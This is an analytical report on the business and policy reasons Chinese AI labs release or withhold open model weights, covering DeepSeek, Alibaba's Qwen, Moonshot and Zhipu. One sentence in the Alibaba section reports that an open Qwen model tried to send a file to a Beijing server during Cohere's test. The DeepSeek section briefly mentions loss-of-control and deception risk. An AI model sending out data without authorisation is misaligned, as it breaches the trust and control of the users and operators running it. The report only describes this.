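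On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, along with figures from that afternoon's traffic. Each Huawei chip serving V4.1 Flash earned the equivalent of 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. An unnamed competing chip, which the industry takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, earned 318.1 yuan, about 2.7 times as much. Huawei's chips can therefore serve a DeepSeek model commercially, but much less productively than the competing chip.

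Training models on Huawei chips is harder than running them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips and that technical problems had forced it to return to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not confirm this.

Chip tuning is a stronger reason for DeepSeek to share weights with chipmakers than to release them publicly. DeepSeek could give a sensitive model to Huawei privately and still get most of the benefit, so chip tuning alone would not be enough reason to publish an automated researcher.

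### A hedge fund's money, then investors' money

For its first three years DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund that Liang co-founded. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022, and its profits paid for the laboratory. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders who might have objected to giving away its main product.

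In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside financing. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL about 5 billion and a national AI investment fund just under 1 billion, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Company records in November showed a second round with 31 outside partners. Press estimates in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), from the business outlet Yicai, put that round at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's valuation at 615.5 billion, with 27% of the money coming from state capital. DeepSeek has not confirmed these amounts.

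The new investors get a share of the profits but almost no say over the company. Their money goes into partnerships run by a company in which Liang holds 99%, and they have no votes. The exception is the national AI fund in the first round, which contributed about 0.3% of the reported valuation. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate that Liang still holds about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. People close to the deal told 杨 (*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 2026) that DeepSeek also vetted its backers and turned down almost all requests for better terms.

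On paper, then, the investors cannot stop Liang from releasing a model, but they can still change his incentives. DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September and has reportedly engaged CITIC Securities to prepare a Shanghai listing, targeted for 2027, although Liang had earlier said he was in no hurry to list. Public shareholders would expect rising profits. Many of the new backers are also potential customers, and some might prefer private access to DeepSeek's best model over a release that helps their competitors equally.

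These pressures have not yet stopped DeepSeek from publishing weights. It released the weights of the official V4 Pro two months after the first round closed. It has, however, raised its prices sharply. Before August, V4 Pro's output cost 6 yuan per million tokens (words or pieces of words). From 17 August it cost 27 yuan in peak hours and half that at other times, according to Qazinform's *DeepSeek rolls out V4 Pro with advanced AI agents*. Across models and types of use, the increases ranged from 50% to more than 1,100%, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Fierce AI Race*. Anyone could download the same model and offer it at a lower price.

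### Does the cost of running a model protect the company that releases it?

Liang says this is possible because the weights are only part of the product. According to Alex He, Liang argues that running a frontier model well is difficult, and running it very cheaply is harder still, because it takes hardware and engineering that don't come with the download.

A rough calculation supports him for small users. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, two standard servers, would hold the official V4 Pro with some memory to spare. At $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own accounts in 2025, they would cost $32 an hour. One person generating 30 tokens a second would get 108,000 tokens an hour, at about $300 per million, compared with DeepSeek's peak price of about $4. If a hundred people shared the chips, each at that speed, the cost would fall to about $3 per million, not counting the computation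 needed to read their prompts. Much of the advantage therefore comes from having enough users to keep the chips busy, which a large company also has.

DeepSeek also cuts costs by reusing earlier calculations. In a long coding session, most of each request repeats the one before, so the server can store its calculations in a cache instead of redoing them. In the December measurements, 97.2% of the input came from the cache, which helps to explain the high revenue per chip. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that the published Huawei code does not include the cache system or the load balancing that a complete online service needs. So DeepSeek has given away much of the engineering that protects it, but this package omits the cache system, which matters a great deal to its costs.

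The prices charged by companies that host other people's models are a more direct test of Liang's argument. In the first weeks after R1's release, the American hosts Together AI and Fireworks charged about $7 to $8 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $2.19, as his argument predicts. But within months, cheaper hosts such as DeepInfra were charging about the same as DeepSeek. The prices are not strictly comparable, because hosts differ in speed and privacy terms and some serve compressed versions. Even so, DeepSeek's lead over the best hosts seems to have lasted only months.

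DeepSeek's low prices were probably not just a subsidy. In March 2025 it published figures for one day on which its chip costs were $87,072 and it would have earned $562,027 if it had billed every token at R1's full price. It said actual revenue was much lower, partly because its app was free. Comparisons with closed models don't help show whether DeepSeek subsidized its prices. Lv reports that V4 Pro costs less than a seventh as much as xAI's Grok 4.6, but other companies that host V4 Pro can undercut Grok too.

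Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that outside hosts benefit Chinese laboratories short of chips. Foreign cloud companies do much of the work of serving the laboratories' models, which spreads the models while Western companies pay for the hardware. This is in tension with Liang's argument. Hosts that can serve DeepSeek's models cheaply help it reach more users but take some of its customers, while without such hosts DeepSeek keeps the customers but has to supply the chips itself.

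The cost argument would be weak for a model that could automate AI research. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. That reasoning would no longer hold once a Chinese model was the strongest. High running costs would also matter less, because a company might pay several times DeepSeek's price for research worth far more. And a model that could do AI engineering could help whoever downloaded it run it more cheaply.

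### The state's interest after R1

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held with experts and business people. On 17 February 2025 he joined the heads of Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies at a symposium on private business chaired by Xi Jinping, and state television showed him there. The official accounts dealt with support for private business in general and mentioned no instruction to DeepSeek about its models.

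Reports of control over DeepSeek's staff are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had advised leading Chinese AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In March, The Information, an American technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and that officials were screening potential investors before they could meet the company. Both reports relied on unnamed people, and neither DeepSeek nor the government has publicly confirmed them. Alex He treats similar reports about Chinese AI talent as one sign that Beijing is also trying to protect its technology.

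If the reports are accurate, the Chinese government let DeepSeek's weights leave the country while keeping its engineers at home. This makes sense if, as Liang has argued, the know-how to build the next model stays with the people. It would make much less sense for a model that could do the engineers' work, because publishing its weights would give people abroad some of the engineers' ability to build the next model.

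### DeepSeek's own conditions for release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its first rules for deciding when to withhold weights, which Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes. They cover four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it in one of three tiers:

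| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

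TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek tests models intended for open release, it leaves out the filters that protect its own service. DeepSeek also says it remains committed to open weights.

The thresholds depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model in L2 could drop to L1 and need less scrutiny, although its abilities had not changed. The reasoning is that publishing a model adds little danger when a more dangerous one is already available. But if several laboratories used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

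DeepSeek also controls how the rules are applied. Its committee has at least seven members from management and from teams such as security, legal and product, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 刘 also explains that DeepSeek judges a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so a model able to deceive people counts as less worrying if it has no tendency to do so. This is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can change its tendencies by fine-tuning it.

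Automated AI research is not one of the four risks. A model could be the best in the world at designing and training other models and still be rated L1 for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. The rules would then hold back its release only if DeepSeek's committee counted research ability as part of the fourth risk, loss of control.

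## Alibaba's Qwen: a flagship withheld, released and withheld again

DeepSeek publishes its flagships as a matter of policy, but Alibaba decides model by model. It kept two flagships private in spring 2026, published the weights of the next one in August and withheld the one after that in November. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba has a large cloud-computing business, so it can earn money from models it publishes as well as those it keeps private. Its record helps show when a company stops wanting to publish.

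### When Alibaba first held back its best model

Commentators disagree about when Alibaba began keeping its best models closed. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster says that Alibaba first kept its best model proprietary shortly before April 2026. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* (2026) dates the closed flagships from late 2025. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an Australian commentary from July 2026, treats Qwen 3.7 as the departure from open releases.

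Alibaba's announcements show that it was withholding its flagship model by spring 2024. On 28 April 2024 it released the open-weight Qwen1.5-110B, which has 110 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, the Qwen team announced "a larger model", Qwen-Max-0428, and offered it only through Alibaba's API, website and app. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, the private model scored 1186 and the open one 1172, which means that people would prefer the private model's answer only about 52% of the time. Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, which it called its "latest proprietary" model (Alibaba, 2025).

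The later dates do mark a change. Until early 2026, Alibaba usually published a large model in each generation, even if it kept a larger one for itself. But the largest 3.6 model on Qwen's list of open releases has 35 billion parameters, compared with 397 billion for Qwen 3.5, and the list includes no 3.7 model.

| Launch | Flagship | Parameters | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Qwen1.5-110B | 110 billion | Yes |
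| Spring 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | Undisclosed, above 110 billion | No |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Undisclosed | No |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | Yes |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | No |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | Yes |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Undisclosed | No; only smaller 3.6 models |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Undisclosed | No |
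| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes, as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 13 August, after a promise on 19 July |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | No; a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model followed on 4 December |

Alibaba's list gives 12 August for the Qwen 3.8 weights, a day earlier than Lv's report. Alibaba had never before published the weights of a Max-tier model, so the release was an exception to its practice, over more than two years, of withholding them.

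### What Alibaba gave away in August

The public version of Qwen 3.8 does less than the one Alibaba sells. According to Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model, the downloadable version reads only text and always reasons at length before answering. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max also reads images, can answer without reasoning, handles longer inputs by default and comes with built-in tools. Qwen recommends Alibaba's API to people who do not want to run their own servers. Alibaba also attached a custom licence to the weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), although it published the small Qwen4 model in December under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

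Alibaba nonetheless published a model that it considered very good at research. By its own measurements, Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published AI papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88.8. Alibaba used a version of the test that grades only the code a model writes and doesn't check whether the experiments give the right results, so the score is weak evidence of skill at original research. Still, a high score on a research test apparently did not stop Alibaba from releasing the model in August.

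### Free models and rented servers

Alibaba earns money when people run models on its computers, and its free models work as advertising for its paid services. A developer might download a small Qwen model, build a product with it and then need more chips than they own to serve thousands of users. Alibaba Cloud rents out those chips, runs the same model as a service and sells access to a stronger Qwen model when the small one is no longer enough. With the largest models, developers need the extra chips from the start. NVIDIA notes that running Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B takes computing on the scale of a data centre.

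In September 2025 Alibaba said that it had published more than 300 models, which people had downloaded over 600 million times, and that over a million companies and individuals had used Qwen on its Model Studio platform. Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations* reproduces the announcement, in which Alibaba also reaffirmed a plan to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Both the free and the paid sides are large, but these figures don't measure how many paying customers came because of a free download, and the argument for giving models away depends on that.

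The strategy now extends to chips. Alibaba published its first open Qwen4 model on 4 December 2026 and offered it on its own platform the same day, running on Zhenwu chips from its subsidiary T-Head, as 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026) reports. A popular model that runs well on these chips helps to sell them, and T-Head has filed for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong.

Customers can also run a Qwen model on servers they rent from Amazon or buy themselves, and Alibaba then earns nothing. A smaller cloud company may offer the same model more cheaply, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba accepts this loss when the model brings in enough other business.

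### Why a stronger model favours selling access

Alibaba loses more sales by publishing a model's weights as the model improves. If a Qwen model is clearly worse than the best American ones, customers who want the best will go to OpenAI or Anthropic whatever Alibaba does, so publishing the weights loses it few sales. As Qwen catches up, Alibaba can compete for those customers, who spend the most, but if the weights are public, every other cloud company can compete for them with the same model.

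The benefits of publishing do not grow at the same rate. A good small model is enough to get developers used to Qwen, and Alibaba can publish one without giving away its flagship. It chose this arrangement in November. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the model narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test in Alibaba's own measurements, 75.7 to 74.2, but fell well behind it on another, 48.5 to 59.6. The press release, quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, promised only "open-weight, smaller-scale models" from the series.

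Alibaba does not seem to be charging extra for exclusivity yet. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than the $2 and $6 charged for the open Qwen3.8-Max at its launch. The closed model also uses about 25% fewer parameters for each token, 71 billion instead of 95 billion, so Alibaba may have passed on the saving. Withholding the weights prevents other companies from offering the same model at a lower price.

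Alibaba would have another reason to withhold a model that could automate AI research. The company has made artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, its primary goal, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Such a model would help Alibaba's own laboratory, but publishing it would give the same help to every rival with enough chips. The release would have to be very valuable as advertising for Alibaba's cloud services to make up for that.

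### The dispute of January 2026

Citing a report of 30 January 2026 in the Chinese outlet The Paper, Cheung and Wang describe a disagreement within Alibaba over this trade-off, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management gave higher priority to API revenue. They say the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead and its best-known advocate among outside developers, announced in early March that he was also leaving, but did not publicly blame the release policy.

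The evidence that the dispute made either man leave is thin. Cheung and Wang cite only one press report and hedge the connection, and senior researchers were leaving many AI companies that year for better pay or their own start-ups. The disagreement is easier to believe, because the two groups' interests differ. Researchers gain a reputation when others use their work, while managers are responsible for the cost of the computers. The Strategist's author heard of the same division at Moonshot in May, between the research and marketing teams.

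Alibaba published the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model about two weeks after The Paper's report, a decision the technical team would have welcomed. It then followed the managers' view for Qwen 3.6 and 3.7, went against it in August and followed it again in November.

### Were Chinese companies going closed?

In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argued in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* that Alibaba's choice was part of a general trend. It noted that Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and that Zhipu was keeping its GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk attributed the trend to the companies' need to make money.

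The argument starts from the cost of training and serving models, which American companies cover with outside investment on a scale that Chinese ones cannot match. ChinaTalk estimated that Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. Officials in Beijing praised open source but did not fund it. Giving models away had won Chinese companies attention in 2025 but not the money to buy chips, so they would sell access to their best models and publish smaller ones to win customers abroad. ChinaTalk expected most of the remaining open releases to come from companies a little behind the Chinese frontier. It predicted that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the "business reality facing the other labs".

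Releases over the summer went against that prediction. DeepSeek published V4 within weeks, and Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 by early July. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, after the model had topped a front-end coding leaderboard. In August Zhipu published GLM-5.3 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.8. These were among the best models in China. The Strategist counted Alibaba as the only company that had published its flagships and then stepped back from doing so.

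The prediction looked better by November, at least for Alibaba, which released Qwen4-Max without weights. But Alibaba is far richer than Moonshot or Zhipu, and if a lack of money forced companies to sell access, the start-ups should have stopped releasing weights first. A better explanation is that Alibaba already has what the start-ups are trying to get by publishing, namely a well-known name, a sales force and a cloud platform with many customers. ChinaTalk was right that revenue matters, but the companies that most need revenue may also most need the attention that brings it.

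The state has also begun to provide money, as in DeepSeek's two financing rounds. But the investors bought shares in the company rather than paying for open models, so the funding only partly addresses ChinaTalk's complaint.

### Business or government?

Webster thought Alibaba kept models closed in spring 2026 as a company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still releasing open models. If Beijing had wanted to stop open releases, it probably would not have restrained only Alibaba. Alibaba was also withholding its Max models two years before anyone reported official plans to limit exports of AI models, which supports his interpretation.

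The July promise is harder to explain. According to an article in The Strategist, Alibaba probably promised to open Qwen 3.8 because Xi Jinping had called for openness at the Shanghai AI conference a few days earlier. The timing fits, and Alibaba has reason to please Beijing, which disciplined it harshly in 2021. But Alibaba also risked losing developers to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had launched on 16 July, three days before the promise. Either motive would have been enough to prompt it. The Ministry of Commerce had also called in Alibaba and other companies to discuss limits on advanced models, so the government as a whole was not clearly pushing for release.

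By November the ministry had published its draft export controls. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that the proposal could restrict overseas deployment of models deemed "world-leading", and mentioned the unreleased Qwen4-Max weights alongside it. They did not report that anyone had ordered Alibaba to withhold the weights. Alibaba also had its own security concerns. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Alibaba also stripped Qwen4-Max's training data of material that would teach hacking.

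One reason to think this was a business decision is that Alibaba went back to its usual practice. It also sells Qwen4-Max through its cloud regions in Singapore and Virginia, which suggests that it runs copies of the model outside mainland China. If Alibaba had mainly feared a rule against overseas deployment, it would have had reason to hesitate over those sales too.

The draft rules could have influenced Alibaba even without an order, because it cannot take back weights once they are published. If the final rules required a licence, it could switch off its service in Virginia the same day. Waiting was therefore safer until the terms were known, and it also protected Alibaba's sales. If Alibaba publishes the Qwen4-Max weights soon after the ministry settles the rules, the draft probably caused the delay. If it keeps them private even though the final rules permit open release, the reason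 was probably revenue.

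## Moonshot and Zhipu: start-ups that need both trust and revenue

Alibaba could withhold Qwen4-Max and still sell it to companies that already rent its servers. Moonshot and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, have to win customers with the models themselves. Zhipu's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in AI Proem's *First Chinese LLM to IPO* that Alibaba and ByteDance have cloud services "but we don't". Moonshot and Zhipu kept their flagship models closed in 2024 and began publishing the weights in 2025. Their reasons for the change help show what might make them reverse it.

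### Moonshot's change of mind

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023, and its first Kimi model was closed. Yang defended that choice in a March 2024 interview quoted in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026). He said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". He expected laggards to open-source their models instead.

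After DeepSeek released R1, the Kimi app fell from third to seventh place in China by monthly users, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and of K2.5 in January 2026. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says Moonshot began releasing weights because its first, closed Kimi model was poorly received. But the app ranked third before R1, which suggests that losing users to DeepSeek mattered more.

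In August 2025 Yang described open release as partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He said it did not help improve the base model but did help find customers, such as a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2. This is consistent with what he said in 2024, because Moonshot was then well behind the best American companies. By the same reasoning, Moonshot would have little reason to publish a model that led the world.

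### What Kimi K3 could do and who could run it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own apps and API. It published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule according to Cheung and Wang. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, and was then the largest open-weight model in the world.

In July, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 also displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for building web pages, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China (2026).

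Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, its report on the model, gives a more mixed picture. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, which put it between Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against Fable 5's 53.3. On PostTrainBench, where an AI agent tries to improve a small language model by training it further, K3 scored 36.6, behind Fable 5 at 41.4 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6. Moonshot ran all three models on PostTrainBench itself, using weaker chips than the official test does. The results still suggest that it gave away a model about as good at this part of AI research as some of the best closed ones.

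Few people can run K3 themselves. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot has already compressed them to about half a byte per parameter, so users cannot shrink them much further without losing quality. The model's page on Dell's version of Hugging Face lists one compatible server, built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of those chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model, but such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. A large company or a well-funded university could run K3 for its own staff, but almost everyone else would have to use a hosting company.

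### A licence that charges the hosts

Moonshot uses its licence to take advantage of this dependence on hosts. The K2 licence was the MIT licence plus a requirement that very large products display the model's name. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the main Hugging Face page for K3, contains a new licence with a further condition for companies that sell access to the model.

| Who uses K3 | What the licence requires |
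|---|---|
| A company using it internally | No payment or display of the name |
| A host whose group has had revenue of $20 million or less over any 12 months | No separate agreement |
| A host whose group has had more than $20 million over any 12 months | A separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| A product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Prominent display of "Kimi K3" |
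| A customer of Moonshot or of a host it has certified | Neither of these conditions |

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. By early September Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Webster notes that Alibaba also sought a share of hosts' revenue when it published Qwen 3.8 in August.

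DeepSeek has no right to a share of the revenue of companies that host its models, and cheap hosts were matching its price for R1 within months. On the day K3's weights came out, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host that has to share its revenue has less room to undercut the developer, though one day's prices are weak evidence that the licence is why most hosts matched Moonshot's price.

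The licence would work less well for a model that could automate AI research. Hosts would still pay, but the model would be most valuable inside another company's laboratory, where the licence lets the company use it for free. A rival could use the model to design a better one and owe Moonshot nothing until the rival sold something that counted as the original model's output. Moonshot could write a stricter licence, but it would struggle to prove what a competitor had done on private servers.

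### American and Chinese reactions to K3

K3 started an argument in the United States about whether to restrict Chinese open models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish models this good. He suggested that the Trump administration's best move would be to create regulatory risk around Chinese models so that banks and other regulated companies avoided them. He later called this a prediction rather than a recommendation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies also warned officials in a letter that restrictions would hurt American start-ups, according to The Week's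 *AI*.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Antena 3 CNN reports that Moonshot denied this. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Kotasthane and colleagues mention that K3 has identified itself as Claude, but a model could learn to do that from ordinary web text. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot reached its position partly by copying a stronger closed model, and it is further from leading the field than its scores suggest.

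President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW reports. Moonshot's new licence would make such a block easier. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that a court might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information. But an American host that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, and the Commerce Department could block that transaction. Moonshot has therefore gained revenue from American hosts but also become more exposed to American law.

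Chinese officials did not publicly object to the release. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) advertised K3 in English two days after its launch. In the autumn, Chinese regulators opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, but Moonshot still published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot kept K3's licence conditions, cut the API price by a third and removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so it exceeds the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in October's draft export controls.

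### Zhipu and customers who won't use a Chinese API

Zhipu, founded in 2019, began working on large language models before most of its Chinese rivals, and it kept its flagship model closed in 2024. In a November 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, Li said the company later moved to open weights because it had learned from R1 that a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from its API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said.

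Zhipu also had trouble selling a closed model abroad. Li said it was hard to become known in the United States "because people just don't accept your API". American customers want their data stored in the United States, but a request to Zhipu's API goes to a Chinese company. If Zhipu publishes the weights, these customers can run the model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks, and Zhipu never sees their data. Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers and a researcher at an American institute, said he could not sign up for such an API at work but did use several Chinese models to train his own.

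Some Chinese customers have the same worry. Li described companies that cannot send their data to outsiders, even Zhipu or Alibaba, so they pay other firms to install DeepSeek's models on their own chips. Zhipu can sell to these companies only if its model can run on their premises.

Open weights also protect customers from losing access. The Strategist notes that Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, a day after Anthropic cut international access to Fable 5. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August. In Moonshot's comparisons, GLM-5.3 scores 66.9 on DeepSWE and GLM-5.2 scores 46.2, but Moonshot took the GLM-5.2 score from Zhipu's announcement, so the test conditions may differ.

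Customers would be even more distrustful if the model could automate AI research. A foreign laboratory would be very reluctant to send its unpublished ideas to a server run by a Chinese competitor, so Zhipu could hardly sell to it through an API. But Zhipu could win such a customer without publishing the weights, by licensing them privately and installing the model on the customer's own machines. Customers would have almost as much control over their data as with a public release, and Zhipu could charge them and choose whom to supply. Zhipu would mainly lose the fame that first brought it foreign customers.

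Zhipu's leaders have also kept the option of closing a model. Tang Jie, its co-founder, wrote in the *People's Daily* in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", to build an ecosystem while safeguarding national security.

### Earning money from a free model

Zhipu's customers often ask Li why they should pay for its service when the weights are public and they could run GLM themselves. He answers that Zhipu offers better engineering, meaning faster output and extra tools such as search. Zhipu also sells programmers a monthly subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, which Li says makes users "more sticky" because they need not worry about the cost of each request. The plan costs about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

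The approach has brought in a lot of new business. Zhipu's revenue from its platform and API services grew more than 27-fold in the first half of 2026, and its net loss narrowed (Yicai Global, *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*, 2026).

Moonshot has not published accounts, and its figures come from people familiar with its fundraising. They put its annual recurring revenue, a projection of a year's sales from current business, at $300 million in June and $1 billion by early October, and expected $2 billion by December, according to *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Revenue jumped after K3 launched, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from publishing the weights. K3 was also a much better product, and for its first eleven days customers could get it only from Moonshot.

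### What investors want

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. The price peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June and had fallen to HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). *Z.AI Aktie* (2026) lists a price of HK$379.20 on 1 December, still more than three times the listing price. Bloomberg attributed the autumn fall to growing competition and new American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to 黃's *智譜從暴漲近20倍到暴跌85%*.

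Zhipu has kept publishing its models since it listed, and shareholders have not so far punished it for giving them away. Its shares jumped when it published GLM-5.2, though Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 abroad may have helped as much as the release. In September, after GLM-5.3, Zhipu raised about $5 billion for its next generation of models, about $2 billion of it from new shares (TechNode, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*, 2026) and most of the rest from convertible bonds.

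Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong in as little as six months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). Its valuation rose from over $30 billion in July to about $50 billion in October, and the company now aims to list in the first quarter of 2027. K3's licence suits a company about to go public, because Moonshot can show shareholders both rapid growth abroad and a claim on other companies' sales.

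Investors in a young company mostly pay for growth, and open release has helped Moonshot and Zhipu grow. The case for open release weakens, as it did for Alibaba, when a company has many customers to lose. Moonshot already keeps each new model to itself for a short time. It released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after launching each model. It could extend that period to several months without abandoning open weights. If a model could do AI research, even a few months of exclusive use might let Moonshot build its successor before anyone else had the original.

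The Strategist article describes the same conflict inside Moonshot. Technicians there told the writer, who visited China in May, that the research team favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. This account comes from one visitor and gives only the technicians' side, but the K3 release two months later gave the researchers public weights and the marketing staff a short exclusive period and payments from hosts.

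### Why ByteDance can stay closed

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed, and The Strategist reports that it also withholds its best image and video generators. It has not needed open weights to find customers. Li believes that ByteDance dominates the sale of API access to Chinese companies, which want a balance of performance and price. It also has its own cloud platform, advertising income from its video apps, and more chips than a start-up can afford.

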